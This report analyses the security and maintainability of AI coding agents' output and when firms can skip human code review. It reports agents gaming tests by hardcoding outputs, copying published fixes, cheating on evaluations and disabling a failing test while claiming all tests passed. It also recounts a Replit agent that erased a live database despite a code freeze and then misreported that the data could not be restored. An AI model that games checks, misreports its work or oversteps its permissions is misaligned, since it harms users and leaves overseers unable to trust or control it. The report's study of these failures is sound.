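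Reading the repository can make an agent's code less secure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) created 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one task than in the other. When that existing code was less secure, the share of solutions that compiled and withstood a known attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

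In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol read another file that performs a similar operation and included a bounds check only when that file had one. With retrieval, an agent doesn't have to guess how a project works, but it may repeat mistakes in the code it finds. The existing code had a smaller effect when the new program didn't depend on it. For separate web services, the average gap between results with secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 points.

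The agents often introduced flaws that they were able to detect. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review by the same model might therefore be worthwhile, despite the poor record of self-critique on reasoning problems. But Sun and colleagues tested this only on code they knew to be vulnerable, so we can't tell from the figure how many false alarms such a review would raise.

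Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a repair. *SecProbe* (2026) tests whether agents can identify and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. The best combination of model and scaffold passed only 28% of runs, but average partial scores ranged from 51 to 76, so many patches removed some of the problem.

Companies that sell security products publish similar warnings. DryRun Security, which sells code review software, reported that 26 of 30 pull requests written by agents contained at least one vulnerability. This finding agrees in direction with the academic results, but it is weaker evidence because the company benefits from alarming figures, the sample is small, and an attacker may not be able to exploit a flaw that a scanner reports.

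### Code that agents keep extending

A patch can work, resist attack and still make the next change harder. Most benchmarks miss this because the task ends after one patch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems whose requirements grow in stages, with 196 stages in total. An agent starts each stage with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it. One problem begins with a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

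The agents never saw the tests. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model passed every stage of any problem. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier stages still apply, so one uncorrected mistake can make an agent fail all the later stages. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages if we count only the tests for each stage's new requirements.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions, which they call erosion. Each function gets a mass:

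mass = CC × √lines

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function, so every extra condition raises it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the invoice program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a CC of 2 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100, or 160, and the small ones have 8 each, or 80 together, so erosion is 67%. If an agent adds support for more banks inside the large function, raising it to a CC of 20 and 121 lines, erosion rises to 73%.

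Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, mostly written by people. The verbosity ratio may be inflated because Orlanski and colleagues based the list of patterns partly on agents' habits. The erosion measure doesn't have that bias, but small programs written in a few sessions are not closely comparable to established projects.

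Asking for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline afterwards. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem. Tangled code is a likely cause, but the later requirements may also be harder. If tangled code is the cause, a firm whose staff never read the code would still pay more for inference as it worsened, and a growing share of the firm's changes might fail.

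### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent trained to pass tests is rewarded for any code that passes them. Suppose the only test for the invoice bug checks that 03/04/2026 becomes 3 April. One attempt repairs the date helper, while another adds a line that returns 3 April whenever the input is exactly 03/04/2026. Both earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning makes both more likely.

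Difficult tasks make this worse. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and passes the tests with a shortcut in another 10%, five out of six rewarded attempts are shortcuts. Training reinforces whatever passes the tests, so the model can learn shortcuts without any intent to deceive.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code that works only for a known test input, but not from copying an existing solution. In METR's 2025 study, the agents could not see the tests, but in several runs they found the human solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those runs. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied patch may be good code, but it doesn't show that the agent can fix a new bug, which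 has no published fix to copy.

Some tests are easy to pass, by accident or on purpose, without solving the problem. Wu and colleagues found that many of the existing security tests they started with read the program's source text instead of running it, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. They rewrote the tests and tried each set on a decoy, the vulnerable program with the lines of the correct fix pasted in as comments. They kept a task only if its tests rejected the decoy. They also deleted the project's Git history and cut off network access.

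A firm can try decoys on its own tests, but only for shortcuts it has thought of. Sumner found the empty functions in Bun's translation, and METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, by checking how the agents passed as well as whether they passed.

### Damage outside the code

Even perfect tests of the finished code would not show what an agent did while writing it. Wu and colleagues' grading software, for example, copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh container and tests them there, so an agent that deleted everything else on its computer could still get full marks.

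In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing and hosting programs. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent ran commands that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried restoring it and succeeded.

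The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause because a model generates explanations of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Most of what is publicly known comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, so the case can't show how often agents delete data.

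Lemkin's data needed a hard limit like those Sumner later set for Bun's agents through the operating system. Telling an agent to change nothing only makes a destructive command less likely, but if the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, a command to delete them fails.

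## How reliable code must be when nobody reviews it (2026)

Limiting an agent's permissions can protect a database, but it doesn't make the agent's patches correct. To check correctness, firms ordinarily have a colleague read each patch, but agents can now write patches faster than colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

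The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He et al. credit the tools with raising the number about 1.46-fold. Because more people were also contributing, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

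The company made up for the shortfall in human review mostly with automatic review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

No sudden drop in quality followed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that has become harder to maintain.

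Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people and AI wrote code together, contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. In repositories run largely by AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and that the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

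A shortage of reviewers leaves some code unread and may also keep some from being released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. They attribute the difference to later work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products.

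They express this with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage of production, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, that value gives:

output = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage, both relative to their earlier levels. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26% if H stayed at 1. If X rose to 2.8 and H doubled, output would be about 2.3 times its earlier level.

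Review is unlikely to be the only limit. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main marketplaces but no increase in total use, so some of the extra software may have had little value. Even so, a firm with patches waiting for review has reason to ask whether that review is necessary.

### When review is worth its price

A firm can answer by comparing two costs. Let s be the share of patches that are correct once they have passed the automatic checks. A person charges R to review a patch and catches a share d of the errors that remain. An error that reaches users costs L more, on average, than one caught in review. The expected cost per patch is then:

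with review: R + (1 − s)(1 − d)L

without review: (1 − s)L

Skipping the review is cheaper when (1 − s)dL is less than R, which means:

s > 1 − R ÷ (dL)

Suppose a review costs $50 and the reader catches 60% of errors, like the reader in the report's first example of unreviewed patches.

| Cost of an escaped error (L) | Success rate at which skipping review breaks even | Wrong patches at that rate |
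|---|---|---|
| $500 | 83.3% | 1 in 6 |
| $5,000 | 98.3% | 1 in 60 |
| $50,000 | 99.83% | 1 in 600 |
| $500,000 | 99.98% | 1 in 6,000 |

These inputs are illustrative, and every firm would need its own. At $5,000 per error, review lowers the cost per patch from $250 to $150 if the agent has a 95% success rate, but raises it from $50 to $70 if the rate is 99%. On METR's curves, even an agent with a 40-hour time horizon reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person minutes or less.

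The threshold depends on what a review costs per error caught, so hurried reviews are no better value. If a quick approval costs $5 and catches only 5% of errors, letting the other 95% through, the threshold when each error costs $5,000 is 98.0%, almost the same as for a careful review.

AI-written code may also take more of a reviewer's time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, although the number of review rounds did not increase. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Harder reviews raise R, which lowers the threshold and gives a firm more reason to skip review.

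The formula leaves out several costs, most of which are reasons to keep the reviewer. It treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads one date format may repeat the mistake in a hundred patches. At $5,000 per mistake, the average cost is unchanged, but the firm may have to pay $500,000 in one week. A reviewer who notices the first mistake can prevent the other 99.

It also needs a meaningful average for L, which rare disasters make almost impossible to observe. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost $500 and the last one leaks every customer's bank details, at a cost of $10 million. The average is about $10,500, which puts the threshold at 99.2%. Yet after 200 escaped errors, there is an 82% chance that all of them cost $500, and the firm would then calculate a threshold of 83.3% from its records. If the disaster would close the firm, it shouldn't rely on an average anyway, because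 it would not survive to benefit from the years with smaller losses.

Finally, people learn how a program works by reviewing changes to it. When they stop, they will probably take longer to repair the next serious fault, and they will catch fewer errors if they start reviewing again. The formula evaluates each patch separately, so it leaves out this gradual loss of knowledge.

### What automatic checks can add

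Better automatic checks raise s without using a person's time. Let p be the share of patches that are correct before a check, a the share of correct patches that the check accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted patches that are correct is:

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)f)

Mohsin and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 27% before they trained an agent to write better tests and 12.6% afterward. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 800 are correct, and the check accepts 90% of the correct ones. At the 27% rate, it accepts 720 correct patches and 54 wrong ones, so 93.0% of the accepted patches are correct. At 12.6%, it accepts about 25 wrong ones and the share rises to 96.6%, which is still below the 98.3% needed when an error costs $5,000.

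Adding more checks is the natural next step. The third column of the table assumes that each check errs independently of the others. The fourth assumes that a fifth of the wrong patches contain subtle faults, which pass each check 63% of the time, and that the checks catch all other faults. In both columns, a single check accepts an average of 12.6% of wrong patches.

| Number of checks | Correct patches rejected | Accepted patches that are correct, independent errors | Accepted patches that are correct, some faults subtle |
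|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 19% | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 99.93% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 34% | 99.99% | 98.8% |

If the checks make errors independently, two are enough for a $5,000 error and four for a $500,000 error, though four checks also reject a third of the good work. When faults are subtle, four checks are less effective than two independent ones. If the second check accepts exactly the same patches as the first, the share stays at 96.6%.

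The fourth column is closer to what engineers have found with safety-critical software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program so that one version could mask another's faults. This improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the rest are more likely to fail on it too.

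Agents built on the same model can also fail together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which this happened often, and concludes that one can't simply multiply the agents' reliabilities. The US aviation regulator's guidance, FAA *AC 25.1309-1B*, counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A firm that followed this guidance would count two reviews by the same model as one until it had evidence that their mistakes differed.

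### How much testing can prove

A firm can use the threshold only if it knows its agent's success rate. If the failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Showing that fewer than 1 patch in 60 is wrong therefore takes 180 correct patches in a row, and showing that fewer than 1 in 6,000 is wrong takes 18,000. This holds only if reviewers recognise every wrong patch. If they catch only 60% of errors, the trials need 300 and 30,000 patches, and at $50 a review the larger trial would cost $1.5 million.

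The agent must also stay the same during the trial. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, so a firm that upgrades its model every few months might never finish collecting 30,000 reviews. A good record on a few projects doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for the expected chance that a method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, starting from no other knowledge:

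(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten faultless projects, that is 11/12, or about 92%.

The same difficulty applies to a program that is already running, except that the evidence is counted in hours of use instead of patches. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, there is an even chance of another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore good evidence about the next few hundred, but they can't support a claim about the next million.

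In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked through an aviation example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance that a program fails during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a program would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

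Fixing faults as they are found improves reliability more and more slowly. In one debugging record that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Testing reveals the common faults first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An agent may repair a fault within minutes, but the fault has to be found first.

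Programs that handle few inputs are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target drops to 1.3 years. An invoice program that runs one batch a night is closer to this case than to a flight computer. Someone still has to know the right answer for every test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the testing software can judge the results correctly. They also rejected a single fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

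The aviation target comes from an aim of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Dividing that rate among an assumed 100 potentially fatal failures gives one in a billion hours for each. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the same figure as the European meaning of "extremely improbable". Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults, so manufacturers did not have to show by testing that their software met it.

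The FAA guidance addresses mistakes in requirements, design and implementation through development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected them. It says that numerical methods should supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, while another part concedes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

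These industries therefore rely on evidence about how people built the software as well as evidence about how it behaves. Code that nobody has read provides less evidence of the first kind, so the case for dropping review is weakest where a failure could kill someone.

### Substitutes for a reader

Most software has no such target, and a firm can try to replace the reader with something cheaper, most often a second agent that reviews the first one's work. Measured results are mixed. The verifier that Hu and Chong trained caught 64% of failed runs, about the same share as the reader in the threshold example, while the agents that reviewed Bun's translation missed at least 19 regressions.

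A reviewing agent that is no better than a person can still make human review uneconomic by catching the same errors. If a person would catch 60% of errors when reviewing alone but only 20% of those the agent misses, the threshold at $5,000 per error drops from 98.3% to 95%. The errors that remain are the ones both would miss. A firm can reduce them by using a different developer's model as the reviewer, and by withholding the coding agent's explanation from it, as Sumner did.

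Comparison with a reference program solves a different problem, because the reference supplies the right answer for any input without a person. In the invoice example, the firm could compare the old and new versions of its program on last year's bank payments. The patch that breaks the import would change the dates of payments made on 132 days of the year, so a comparison that included a payment from any of those days would reveal the fault that the firm's tests missed.

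However, the comparison doesn't show which changes are wanted. The same patch is supposed to change how the program reads invoices, so someone has to decide that invoice dates should differ and payment dates should not. The comparison also doesn't reveal faults that both versions share, like the memory error that Bun's agents copied.

Machine-checked proof goes further than any test because it covers every possible input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a person or an agent then writes a proof that the code meets it. A small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. They can read the specification instead of the code, which saves time if the specification is much shorter.

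But the proof shows only that the code meets the specification. If the specification requires every date to start with the day, an agent can prove its patch correct and still break the American bank's payments. If the agent also writes the specification, it can repeat its misunderstanding there, as it can in a test.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs. The proof itself may contain a mistake, which they expected better tools to make less likely. The deeper problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples in 1993. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, a firm has no value of f to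 put into the formula for proofs.

Staged release accepts that some errors will escape and tries to make them cheaper. The firm gives a new version to a few users, watches for trouble and returns everyone to the old version, a step called rollback, if it finds any. Suppose an error would cost $500,000 if it reached all users, the first stage covers 1% of them, and the cost is proportional to the number affected. If monitoring notices 90% of errors during the first stage, the expected cost is:

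0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $54,500

The threshold for skipping review then drops from 99.98% to 99.85%. Making the first stage ten times smaller saves only another $4,050, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from errors that monitoring misses. Monitoring that detects 99% of errors instead of 90% would cut the expected cost to $9,950 and the threshold to 99.2%. Spending on better monitoring is therefore more worthwhile than making the first stage extremely small.

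Some errors are hard to notice at any stage. If a fault affects one import in 1,000, the first stage needs about 3,000 imports for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. The wrong payment dates also produce no error message, so the firm would have to compare its records with the bank's to find them. Rollback restores the earlier version of the program, but it can't recall a leaked file or an email to a customer, and it leaves wrong entries in the accounts.

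The fail-safe principle in the FAA guidance suits such cases better. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the failure isn't catastrophic. They use backups, separation between parts, warnings and limits on how far damage can spread. According to the guidance, one of these alone is seldom enough. For the invoice firm, the principle would mean keeping a restorable copy of the accounts and preventing the import from sending money. Both measures reduce L whether or not anybody reads the code.

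### Whether people can stop reading code

George Hotz, a well-known programmer who spent six months trying coding agents, expects their use to become one of the software industry's most costly mistakes. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be one of the most costly* reports that he thinks agents' faults are getting harder to detect as the models get better at imitating good code. He thinks large organisations face the most risk because their weaker programmers can't recognise bad output. One of his examples is a model that disables a failing test and then reports that every test passed.

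If Hotz is right that faults are becoming less visible, people reading the code will catch fewer of them, and under the threshold formula, a less effective review is easier to justify dropping. His argument therefore supports limiting what agents write more than it supports having people read more of it.

An OpenAI developer who goes by "roon" accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Roon expects programmers to soon stop reviewing code by hand. Roon thinks AI will make mistakes that bring down whole systems, and that the bugs will be hard to find, but that someone will eventually fix them. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a program whose failures are visible and repairable, but not for one that could leak bank details, which no later fix can recover, or one with a fault so rare that it first appears years after release.

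Andrej Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in 2026, holds a position between the two. He says that skilled use of agents can make a programmer far more than ten times as productive. He also told an interviewer that the agents' code works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle, and he thinks planning and understanding still need people. The Decoder presents this as support for Hotz's concerns about quality. The growing complexity that Orlanski and colleagues measured in agents' programs also supports those concerns, and decisions made one patch at a time don't account for the harm it causes.

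Some people in the industry would give agents more independence as they prove reliable. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion piece by a product executive at the software company Gearset, argues that there are too many decisions for a person to review each one. It proposes that agents' changes go through the same tests and approvals as everyone else's, and that agents gain responsibility gradually, as new employees do. Gearset has developed its own agent, so it benefits if firms accept this. The comparison with employees also has a weakness, because they don't change overnight as an agent can after a model update.

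He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Companies can use the threshold to choose these changes. A mistake in the layout of an internal report might cost $500, so an agent that gets nine in ten such changes right can work without review. A mistake in the payment import could cost a thousand times as much, and ordinary use could not show that the agent is reliable enough.

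A firm that no longer reviews every patch can still review a random sample. Suppose its agents write 6,000 patches a year and each review costs $50. Reviewing them all would cost $300,000, while reviewing 300 would cost $15,000. If reviewers who catch 60% of errors find none in the sample, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 patch in 60 is wrong, which is the standard for errors that cost $5,000. Sampling would also give its programmers a regular reason to look at the code. But the sample could not show that fewer than 1 patch in 6,000 is wrong, because even reviewing all 6,000 and finding no errors would support a limit of only about 1 in 1,200.
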